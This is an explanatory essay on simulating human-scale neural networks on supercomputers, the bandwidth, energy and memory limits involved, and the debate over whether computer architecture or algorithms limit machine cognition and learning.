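maximum speed = Δ / L

times the speed of life, even if the arithmetic takes no time at all. With an exchange every 0.1 milliseconds and a latency of one microsecond, the limit is 100 times faster than life. With an exchange every millisecond, it is 1,000 times.

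| Latency | Exchange every 0.1 ms | Exchange every 1 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 µs (modern InfiniBand link) | 200 times life | 2,000 times life |
| 1 µs | 100 times life | 1,000 times life |
| 5 µs (older InfiniBand link) | 20 times life | 200 times life |

Real limits are lower because a message may have to cross several links and the processors also need time to compute. GPUs also face a delay inside a single machine. Senk and colleagues cite a measurement showing that a program loses at least 2.5 microseconds each time it starts a new batch of work on a GPU. One of the simulators they compare starts four batches per step, so it loses at least ten microseconds per step. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, it can't run faster than about ten times real time. The neuroAIx system already runs at 20 times real time, which leaves it only five microseconds for each step, including communication.

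Locality can let processors exchange spikes less often. A spike that takes two milliseconds to reach its target doesn't have to arrive any sooner in the simulation. If the simulator puts neighbouring neurons on the same processor, most spikes that travel between processors will belong to longer axons with longer delays. But the shortest delay between any two neurons on different processors limits how long the processors can wait between exchanges, so a few fast connections between processors can force frequent exchanges unless the software treats them separately.

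BrainScaleS, a German neuromorphic system, operates continuously instead of in time steps. Each neuron has its own analogue circuit, and the circuits respond to one another's spikes across a single silicon wafer. The system runs 10,000 times faster than a biological brain, so 0.1 milliseconds of brain activity takes ten nanoseconds. A signal in a cable could travel only about two metres in that time, so a machine this fast has to be small. So far, BrainScaleS can hold only a reduced version of the square-millimetre model.

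None of this prevents a conventional machine from matching the brain's speed. A simulation running in real time with steps of 0.1 milliseconds has 100 microseconds per step to compute and communicate, and a network latency of one microsecond uses 1% of that. Long axons in the human brain take about ten milliseconds to carry a signal, 10,000 times as long as the computer network. Large simulations that run slower than real time must be slow for some reason other than latency.

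### From a fly to a human-sized network

In 2025, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories ran a model of the fruit fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. The connections came from a map of a real fly's brain. The model ran orders of magnitude faster than simulations on conventional hardware, and the speedup grew when fewer neurons fired. But the 12 chips can nominally hold 1.4 billion synapses, so the model used less than 4% of their capacity. Its irregular wiring ran into limits on how many incoming and outgoing connections each core can store. Keeping synapses beside the processor can waste much of the memory when the network doesn't match how the chip divides that memory.

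Another 2025 project used Fugaku to simulate the whole cortex of a mouse, with nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. These neurons were much more detailed than those in most large simulations, which treat each cell as a point without branches. The simulation used 145,728 nodes, or one for every 62 neurons, and reportedly ran about 32 times slower than real time. Simulating the 16 billion neurons of a human cortex in the same detail would take nearly 1,800 machines of this size, which would together draw about 46 gigawatts at Fugaku's usual power.

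Simulations the size of a human brain have so far used much simpler neurons. One from 2024 had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs, so each GPU handled about six million neurons and 3.4 billion synapses.

In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) again simulated 86 billion neurons but doubled the number of synapses to 100 trillion. They used 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer with no GPUs, with 11.2 million processor cores in total. About 16 billion of the neurons belong to the cortex, which the model divides into 18,432 blocks. Given the size of a human cortex, each block represents about 14 square millimetres. The model uses brain scans to set how strongly the blocks connect, but it places the connections inside each block at random, following the general statistics of cortical circuits.

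### How CerebroSim hides its messages

CerebroSim divides its work among 294,912 processes, 16 on each node, and each process handles about 292,000 neurons. On average, the spikes from one process have to reach nearly 19,000 others. The messages average only 357 bytes, while the links in a supercomputer work best with packets of four to eight thousand bytes. A 357-byte message sent on its own would use about 4.4% of a link's bandwidth.

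The software deals with this partly by grouping messages. It sends each message through intermediate processes, which combine messages heading the same way into larger packets. Feng and colleagues tried several arrangements of these relays, and a three-dimensional grid was usually the fastest. Some of the alternatives required too many stops, and others caused too much traffic at each stop.

The software also makes use of the delays in axons. A spike in the model takes an average of 75.7 time steps to arrive, and the slowest takes 354, so the program doesn't have to wait for every message after every step. While the processors go on computing, CerebroSim first sends the spikes that are due immediately, then uses any spare capacity to send those due later. The receiving process holds an early spike until the right step, so sending it early doesn't change the result.

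Together, these methods made the whole program 59% to 262% faster than a version built on standard communication software. Although slow axons handicap the brain, they help a machine that simulates it by giving the machine's network thousands of microseconds to deliver most messages.

The benefit depends on each node having enough computing to do while messages travel. When Feng and colleagues increased the number of nodes from 4,608 to 18,432, the full model ran nearly 3.8 times as fast, or 94% of the ideal fourfold speed-up. A model half the size kept 93% of the ideal speed-up on 9,216 nodes but only 71% on 18,432, because each node had so few neurons that the processors finished their work before the messages arrived.

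### How fast CerebroSim runs

Feng and colleagues report that the computation took about 49 minutes, but not how much brain activity it covered, so nobody can calculate the real-time factor directly. If the run covered ten seconds, the factor would be about 290. To run in real time, it would have had to cover the full 49 minutes.

A time step of 0.1 milliseconds is a good guess because it gives a plausible firing rate and axonal delay. If each spike takes four bytes to record, a 357-byte message lists about 89 spikes. For 292,000 neurons and a 0.1-millisecond step, that is about three spikes per neuron per second, almost the same as in the square-millimetre model. The average axonal delay would be 7.6 milliseconds, a little under the ten milliseconds that doctors have measured between regions of the human cortex.

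At every step, each process would receive 357 bytes from each of nearly 19,000 others, or 6.8 megabytes in total, and the 16 processes on a node would together receive 108 megabytes. A LineShine node can receive 200 gigabytes per second, so receiving the data for 0.1 milliseconds of brain activity would take at least 0.54 milliseconds. By this estimate, the simulation would run at least five times slower than real time. It could run faster if processes on the same node shared their incoming messages, but relaying messages through other nodes adds traffic.

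A comparison with the smaller model also suggests that CerebroSim runs slower than real time. Each core in CerebroSim handles about 13 times as many neurons and four times as many synapses as each core of the two AMD processors, which ran the smaller model slightly faster than real time. If the cores are equally fast, CerebroSim should have a real-time factor of about three to nine. Both estimates assume that memory and network work at full efficiency, so the true factor may be much higher.

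If they are roughly right, bandwidth is the main problem and latency hardly matters. LineShine's network has a single-hop latency of 1.07 microseconds, a five-hundredth of the time needed just to take in the data for one step. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about mammalian brains in general, naming memory capacity and the bandwidth between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks, ahead of raw processing power.

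The cortex largely avoids this problem because its axons are dedicated wires. LineShine's switches let it run any network its users want, but they also make all the spikes share each node's eight network connections.

LineShine uses up to 42 megawatts, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026). CerebroSim's share of the nodes would draw about 34 megawatts, as much as 1.7 million human brains. At a real-time factor of five, meaning five seconds of computing per simulated second, it would use about 0.6 microjoules per synaptic event. That is close to what ordinary processors used to simulate a square millimetre of cortex. CerebroSim's model has more than 300,000 times as many synapses, so it is encouraging for conventional machines that the energy per event may have hardly risen. The simulation would still use nearly nine million times as much energy as a brain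 for the same stretch of activity.

### Synapses that never change

CerebroSim's synapses are static, so their strengths don't change during a run. The software picks each neuron's targets, strengths and delays with a pseudo-random number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting number. Instead of storing the synapses, the program can run the generator again when a neuron fires and get the same connections. This wouldn't work for a brain that learns, because learning changes the strengths.

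In a test on 144 nodes that covered 0.78% of the brain's regions, a more compact index reduced memory use to 65% of the original. Regenerating the synapses by calculation, instead of storing them, reduced it to 21.8%.

But a formula can regenerate a synapse only as it first generated it. Once experience has changed a synapse, the machine has to store the new strength, and for a map of a real person's brain it would also have to store where each connection leads. A simulation that has 100 trillion synapses by this method holds very little information about them, because all of it comes from a short program, a set of brain scans and a few random seeds.

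LineShine has enough memory to store every synapse in a brain-sized network, even one that learns. A five-bit strength and a 37-bit address for every synapse would take up 525 terabytes, about 5% of the memory in the nodes that CerebroSim used. Simulated learning usually needs several more numbers for each synapse, such as a record of recent spikes, but even 16 bytes per synapse would use only about 15%.

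Speed is a bigger obstacle for simulations of learning, because the program would have to update connection strengths throughout its memory as the neurons fire. Senk and colleagues write that even the best simulators can't yet study learning in models larger than a square millimetre of cortex. Learning also takes place over minutes, hours or years. At a fifth of real speed, simulating a ten-year childhood would take 50 years. The researchers therefore want simulations to run 100 times faster than real time, so that a day of learning would take about 14 minutes.

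Feng and colleagues give a different reason for leaving learning out. They think biologists don't yet know enough about how synapses change to set the rules for a whole brain.

### Is there a "dimensionality gap"?

A 2026 preprint claims that a structural "dimensionality gap" separates brains from conventional computers. The simulations can test two versions of this idea.

A conventional machine can represent a network as richly connected as a brain. Its memory is a long list of numbered cells, and a list can describe a network of any shape by storing one entry for each link. CerebroSim runs a human-sized network on a machine whose physical wiring looks nothing like a brain's, and the simulation's relays form a three-dimensional grid that exists only in software.

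The other version is about efficiency. A network with many long-range links needs more wire than a flat or branching machine provides, so its messages have to share links. If this were a severe problem, communication should quickly take up most of a machine's time as more of the brain is added. Feng and colleagues increased the model and the number of nodes together, from 144 nodes to 18,432, and kept 91% of the ideal efficiency. Efficiency fell to 77% when they included the time to set up the model and finish the run, mostly because of overheads that have little to do with communication between neurons.

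The gap in efficiency appears as a limit on speed. The half-sized model lost efficiency when each node had too little work relative to its communication, and the same would happen to the full model on a larger machine. A conventional computer can apparently simulate a network of almost any size at a modest speed, but it struggles to run a very large one fast, and it uses a great deal of energy at any speed.

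### Running the network and reproducing a mind

A machine can run a network as large as a human brain without reproducing what any brain does. Feng and colleagues plot spikes from 5,638 neurons in four blocks of the cortex to compare a "normal" version of their model with an "epileptic" one. The normal version fires steadily, while the epileptic one fires more irregularly. The model receives random background input instead of sights and sounds, and it does not control a body or learn. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge a mismatch between the output of such simulations and the signals from brain scanners.

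Steady, irregular firing is a weak test of whether a simulation is right. Senk and colleagues describe a study of the square-millimetre model that replaced individual synaptic strengths with the average for each group of neurons. The usual measures of correlation between neurons did not change. If memories depend on differences between individual synapses, this replacement would erase them all without changing those measures. A simpler mathematical theory can predict much of the model's average activity without simulating single neurons.

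Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, from an emulation, which must produce them through the same internal causes as the original at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions. An emulation of the writer's brain would have the memory or report that it was missing.

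By this standard, CerebroSim couldn't count as an emulation of a particular person, because its synapses aren't copied from anyone's brain. The fly model is closer, because its connections are copied from a real fly. Models of the fly's brain have reproduced some known circuit activity, and models of the worm *C. elegans* have reproduced specific behaviours. But a wiring map usually lacks much of the chemical detail that determines what each synapse does, and researchers rarely have activity recordings from the animal whose brain they mapped.

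Missing data is currently a more basic limit than hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the smallest nervous systems studied. The cost of mapping connections has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping a human brain's neurons would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

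Nobody knows how much detail a brain emulation would need. Fugaku simulated 62 detailed neurons per node, while LineShine simulated nearly five million simple ones. LineShine's nodes are about 35 times as powerful, which explains only a small part of the difference. If simple neurons are enough, a 2026 machine already has enough memory for a human brain. If the emulation must include each neuron's branches and ion channels, or also the chemistry inside its synapses, it would need thousands of such machines.

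## Whether architecture limits machine cognition or only its cost

Copying a brain neuron by neuron is only one way for a machine to do what a brain does, and probably a wasteful one. A program that proves theorems or drives a car can use any method that works. Separating memory from arithmetic might prevent a machine from doing some kinds of thinking, or it might only make them slower and more expensive.

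Some people think any digital machine with enough memory and time can compute whatever a brain computes, so architecture affects only speed and energy use. Others accept this in principle but think the time and energy required will stop machines before they match people. Still others think the brain's physical organisation is itself part of thinking, so a program on ordinary chips would lack that part however well it performed.

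### What universality proves

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. Turing proved that one such machine can imitate any other if someone writes the other machine's rules on its tape. Ordinary computers share this property, called universality, except that their memory is finite. The Church–Turing thesis holds that a universal machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "step-by-step procedure" is an informal idea, but nearly all computer scientists accept it.

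Applying this to brains also requires assuming that some finite procedure can reproduce what neurons do closely enough. Voltages and chemical concentrations vary continuously, so a digital machine can only approximate them. The assumption is unproven but reasonable, because synapses release their transmitter so unreliably that a brain can't depend on very small differences.

Simulating a brain on a single processor would be slow, but in theory the time needed grows only in proportion to the brain's size. If a brain has 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second and the processor handles a billion per second, each second of brain activity takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to simulate. Some computing problems are far harder because each added element doubles the work. If brain simulation were one of these, simulating 86 billion neurons would be hopeless.

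Still, a machine that takes 28 hours to react can't return a tennis serve. Universality also doesn't help us find the right program, and Turing's abstract machine leaves out energy use. Mazviita Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), complains that philosophers of mind have paid too little attention to feasibility. An algorithm that always finishes is useless if it takes longer than the age of the universe.

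### How much arithmetic is enough

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith tried to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to perform the brain's tasks, after consulting more than 30 experts. Carlsmith mainly counts signals between neurons. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, a brain has 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second. Carlsmith allows between one and 100 arithmetic operations for each event, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

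Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed below 10%. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second, so by his estimate a single chip probably does enough arithmetic. Reaching 10²¹ would take a million H100s drawing 700 megawatts.

These figures are estimates of how much computing power would be enough, which may be much more than the minimum. Carlsmith's shorter summary for Open Philanthropy, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, compares the method to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough to build a bridge across the river, but a better design might need far fewer.

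Arithmetic speed also isn't enough to tell whether a real computer could do the job. Carlsmith assumes that the machine has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy, and warns against drawing conclusions about actual machines without checking this. One H100 may do arithmetic fast enough, but storing Cannell's 10¹⁵ bits of weights takes about 1,560 of them.

Someone also has to create the software, and training a network takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. A computer could therefore be powerful enough to run a human-level program even if nobody had enough computing power to train one.

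### Whether moving data will stop AI progress

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers (2025) argues that AI's demand for physical resources will stop it short of general intelligence. Dettmers works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, and is best known for methods that make models smaller. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, but Dettmers's definition also includes physical work.

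The argument begins with the premise that a useful computer has to bring distant pieces of information together and combine them. Smaller transistors make combining information more efficient but help much less with moving it, so memory now takes up most of a chip's area. Dettmers thinks the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, already does both jobs about as efficiently as physics allows.

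According to Dettmers, GPUs stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. Later gains came from changes that engineers can make only once, such as adding high-bandwidth memory or cutting numbers from 16 bits to 8 and then 4. Dettmers expected improvements at the level of whole racks and data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027.

This matters because AI improves slowly with added computation. As a rough model, suppose performance rises by one step each time effective computation grows tenfold, where

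effective computation = money × operations per dollar × efficiency of the software.

When operations per dollar were growing quickly, developers could take these steps without spending much more. If that growth stops and the software stays the same, a developer that spends $1 billion on one step will need $10 billion for the next and $100 billion for the one after. Dettmers concluded in December 2025 that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

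Dettmers is too pessimistic about some of the physics. His claim that the penalty for moving data grows with the square of distance is true only of the delay in a thin wire without amplifiers. With amplifiers, delay grows in proportion to distance, and energy does so with or without them. Memory has also kept improving. Nvidia's Rubin accelerator reads its memory at least five times as fast as the H100 did four years earlier. But Dettmers expected faster memory, and the claim about GPUs concerns performance per dollar.

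Dan Fu, who leads work on GPU software at the company Together AI, replied that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that large training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that systems serving users often use less than 10%. Fu also points out that the models of late 2025 had been trained on older chips, so the results of training on the newest clusters were not yet known.

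Fu's first point gives AI limited room to improve. Raising utilization from 20% to 100% would multiply useful computation by five, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude. When a model serves few users at once, some of the capacity Fu wants to recover is idle because of the memory bottleneck Dettmers describes. Training uses large batches, so better software is more likely to recover capacity there.

Dettmers never estimates how much computation general intelligence needs, which is a bigger gap in the argument. Without that estimate, scaling could slow down as predicted and still provide enough. Dettmers's argument about physical work is mainly that training data for robots is too expensive to collect, which isn't a limit of architecture.

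Fu and Dettmers disagree less about how useful current systems are. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu said that AI agents could already help with some of the hardest GPU programming, and Dettmers urged people to learn to use agents so they wouldn't be left behind. Dettmers later said that an AI model had written more than 95% of the text of *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, mostly from dictated remarks.

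### Cannell's forecast

Cannell agrees with Dettmers that moving data takes the most resources but draws a different conclusion, writing in the comments on *Brain Efficiency* that a lack of algorithmic knowledge was holding AI back. Cannell argued that if developers knew the brain's remaining secrets, they could already train a brain-sized network and run many copies of it on GPUs, at about a kilowatt each.

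That is 100 times as much power as Cannell's figure for the brain and ten times as much as a human body uses. Cannell thinks this hardly matters, because human workers cost 10,000 to 100,000 times more than the energy they use. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a kilowatt costs ten cents an hour, far below any wage in a rich country. The chips cost much more than the electricity, but a machine can use far more energy than a person and still be economical.

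Cannell forecasts that AI will have to become more like a brain to become efficient. Hardware has moved partly in that direction. Olin-Ammentorp notes that weights now use as few as four bits, close to the estimated precision of a synapse. Cerebras and IBM have built chips that store weights next to the circuits that compute with them, and mixture-of-experts models leave most of their weights unused at each step. But these machines still run about a million times faster than neurons, share weights among users and copy them exactly. Engineers seem to be borrowing the parts of the brain's design that save energy while keeping the advantages of digital hardware.

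### Whether the material is part of the computation

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru object to the idea that the brain runs a program that could run elsewhere. They summarise their alternative, biological computationalism, in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), and define biological computation by three properties.

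Milinkovic and Aru conclude that in a brain "the algorithm is the substrate". The brain's computation is hybrid, because discrete events such as spikes both depend on and change continuous voltages and chemical gradients. It is also "scale-inseparable", because ion channels, dendrites, circuits and whole-brain activity all affect one another, so nobody can cleanly separate the algorithm from the hardware. Finally, it is metabolically grounded, meaning that a tight energy supply influences what the brain can represent and how it learns.

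The first property doesn't put brains beyond digital machines, since programs routinely simulate continuous processes in small steps. The third property may explain why brains work as they do, but a machine with a larger power supply might not need the same solutions.

Scale-inseparability is a harder problem for the first view. If every level matters, a simulation might need too much detail for anyone to run. Carlsmith's method, as described in the Open Philanthropy summary, offers a possible answer. What happens inside a cell affects the brain's performance only by changing the signals the cell sends to others, so a model that predicts those signals can leave out the rest, even if the biology has no clearly separate levels.

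Experimenters can test whether a simple model can predict them. Zanichelli and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know how much gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells), particular proteins or non-neuronal cells matter. They propose collecting complete data on wiring, activity and molecules from individual worms, fish larvae and flies, then finding out which details a model needs. If models without ion channels predicted new behaviour as well as models with them, scale-inseparability would be a much weaker argument.

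Milinkovic and Aru focus mainly on consciousness. They accept that digital systems can become more capable, and they don't insist on living tissue, since another material might support the same kind of computation. The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) discusses a question from the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau about why consciousness should need this kind of computation when motor control doesn't. The same kinds of cells move our muscles, yet few people think a robot arm must share their chemistry. One could answer that an arm only has to produce the right movement, whereas the right behaviour might not be enough for experience.

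That answer makes the theory hard to test by observing what machines can do. The NESS (2025), a blog of the New England Skeptical Society, suggests in its discussion of Milinkovic and Aru's paper that experiments alone may never settle the nature of consciousness. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* (2026) grants that a machine might behave in complex ways and model itself in detail without experiencing anything, but adds that a physical difference from living tissue doesn't prove that consciousness requires biology. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (2026) argues that if a machine performs some function without feeling, that doesn't show that feeling plays no part when an animal performs it.

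The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory is also about consciousness rather than ability. According to the theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole. By this measure, a conventional computer would have almost no consciousness even if it simulated a brain perfectly. Under the theory, that computer could still behave exactly like the person whose brain it simulated, so the theory sets no limit on what machines can do.

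### The energy argument against substrate independence

Substrate independence is the claim that thinking doesn't depend on any particular physical material. The philosopher Paul Thagard argues against it in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022). He reasons that real information processing depends on energy, and energy use depends on the material, so information processing does too. Thagard thinks this weakens claims about the feasibility of AI, the moral standing of robots and the transfer of minds to computers.

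Thagard admits that the steps don't strictly prove the conclusion, and the weak point is the word "depends". Every computation needs energy and some material, but not one particular material. The same program can run on chips that differ tenfold in the energy they use. Thagard adds that shortages can have qualitative effects, because an animal that can't feed a large brain will never evolve one. This explains well why brains are efficient, but the limit applies less to machines, because a data centre can buy more electricity.

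Chirimuuta builds a more careful argument on Thagard's. A system is practically medium independent if a formal description accounts for its behaviour and engineers could feasibly run that description in a very different material. Processes that exploit the particular properties of their material use less energy, so evolution would have favoured them. Copying them in another material would take far more resources. Chirimuuta concludes that human-like AGI is unlikely without a breakthrough in bioengineering or in new kinds of computing hardware.

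Other philosophers dispute the premise. Chirimuuta reports that Anderson and Piccinini point to artificial networks that successfully model the visual system, which suggests that the networks and the visual system perform similar computations in different materials. Drayson argues that the physical details affect how a brain computes but not which computation it performs. According to a reply to Chirimuuta on The Brains Blog, medium independence isn't unique to digital machines, since people can send Morse code, for example, in many different media.

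Chirimuuta answers that engineers built computers to carry out formal procedures, whereas brains evolved without being designed to carry out any. A neuroscientist's model of a brain leaves out physical details, but that doesn't prove the brain follows the model. This is a fair objection to inferring how brains work from models of them, but it doesn't show that a machine needs the brain's method. Even if neurons depend heavily on their chemistry, a completely different process might solve the same problems with a reasonable amount of resources.

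### What machines could do in late 2026

Evidence about what models can do has changed quickly since Dettmers wrote. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that the horizon on its mostly software-based tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It estimates a horizon of about an hour for March 2025 and up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, for today's public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

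Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that month showing that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The proof solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, which adds up to about 880,000 hours, or a century of work for a single agent. The article also reports a dispute over credit, in which the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

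Large AI systems like these run on accelerators, most of which keep their weights in memory chips beside the processor. Separating memory from arithmetic therefore doesn't prevent a machine from doing research-level mathematics or several days' worth of programming. The proof also shows how useful it is to be able to copy a model's weights, since a human mathematician can't be copied 10,000 times.

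These results count against Dettmers's timing. At METR's rate, the time horizon would have grown about eightfold in the 11 months after the essay appeared. But the results don't refute the whole argument, because Dettmers's two-year period runs to the end of 2027, and improved software may account for much of the progress. The tasks also involved only computer work, so the results are weak evidence about physical work.

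These results are even weaker evidence about Chirimuuta's claim, which concerns the brain's combination of robustness, adaptability and energy efficiency, because a machine could solve harder problems than any person and still lack that combination. But the results do make it hard to argue that advanced reasoning itself requires brain-like material.

### Learning from single experiences

A person can learn a colleague's name, or that a dog bites, from one event and remember it for years. Language models usually learn in a separate training phase, and their weights then stay fixed while people use them. They can use new information in the text they are working on, or look it up in saved notes, but this doesn't change their weights. Olin-Ammentorp lists learning during use among the main abilities that brains have and current AI lacks.

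People also seem to need far fewer examples than machines do. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* compares a teenager, who learns to drive in less than 100 hours, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have logged millions. This overstates the difference, because the teenager has already spent years learning how objects and people move. A million hours of driving is 10,000 times the 100 hours of lessons, but only about eleven times the roughly 93,000 hours that a 16-year-old has been awake, assuming 16 waking hours a day. The essay itself calls sample efficiency a crude label for a mix of different abilities.

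Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a person uses as much energy in 25 years as it takes to train a model with ten billion weights. The estimate counts the whole body at 100 watts, which gives about 22 megawatt-hours. Training some models of that size has taken much more. By Meta's published figures, training Llama 3 8B took 1.3 million GPU-hours at up to 700 watts, or about 910 megawatt-hours, which is roughly what a person uses in 1,000 years.

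The comparison changes when many people need the same knowledge. Each new person has to spend those 25 years learning, so a million people use 22 million megawatt-hours. A developer trains a model once and can then copy its weights using almost no energy. Training may therefore be an efficient way to produce a million identical learners, even though it is a very inefficient way to produce one. This advantage is much smaller if each copy has to keep learning different things.

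### Hardware or algorithms

Millidge argues that hardware explains many of the differences between brains and artificial networks, and learning seems to be a good example. A synapse can adjust itself on the spot, while a GPU trains most efficiently on large batches of examples, so researchers chose training methods that suited their machines. Olin-Ammentorp uses the phrase "hardware lottery" to make a similar point, that an idea can succeed because it fits the available chips.

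But the energy needed to update the weights doesn't stop a GPU from learning from a single event. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights, and training keeps 16 bytes of data for each, including records of earlier adjustments. Reading and rewriting all of it moves about 2.2 trillion bytes, which takes 54 joules at three picojoules per bit. Even if the whole system used ten times as much energy, the update would use only what a brain uses in 27 seconds.

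It is hard to decide what to change, because an adjustment that fits the new event can damage what the network already knows. One remedy is to train on old examples along with the new one, somewhat as the hippocampus replays memories. If that takes 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, the update needs about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations. An H100 working at 40% of its capacity would use roughly 740,000 joules, as much as a brain uses in ten hours. This choice of algorithm raises the energy more than a thousandfold. Nearly all of the extra energy goes into running the arithmetic units, so moving the memory closer would save little of it.

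Olin-Ammentorp wrote in 2025 that nobody had found an efficient way to select which of a large language model's weights to update. Brains appear to change only the regions involved in an experience. Language models mainly lack an algorithm for doing this, and chips that keep weights in place don't provide one. GPT-OSS-120B generates text much faster on a Cerebras machine than on GPUs, but its weights are the same and stay fixed on both, so it retains no more of what its users tell it.

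Software has also made learning more efficient on ordinary GPUs. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), Dettmers describes training a small model to find a function in a large codebase from a summary of what the function does. After training on 500 examples, the model was almost as good at searching code as the best models of the time. Dettmers's team later adapted a model with 32 billion weights to a private codebase in a couple of GPU-days. Five hundred examples is still far more than one, and the small model had already learned a great deal, but it improved without any change to the hardware.

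These results suggest that algorithms are the more direct explanation, and that hardware is one reason researchers developed the algorithms they did. Hardware would matter more if each user had their own model that kept learning. The models' weights would gradually diverge, so users could no longer share fetched weights and batching would no longer save energy.

A partial solution is to keep most weights fixed and give each user a small additional set, as in QLoRA, a training method that Dettmers helped develop. If each user's set is 0.1% the size of the model, a batch of 100 users adds 10% to the weights the chips have to read. With a 70-gigabyte model, each user would get 70 megabytes, which may be enough to store a person's habits and current projects but probably not decades of new expertise.
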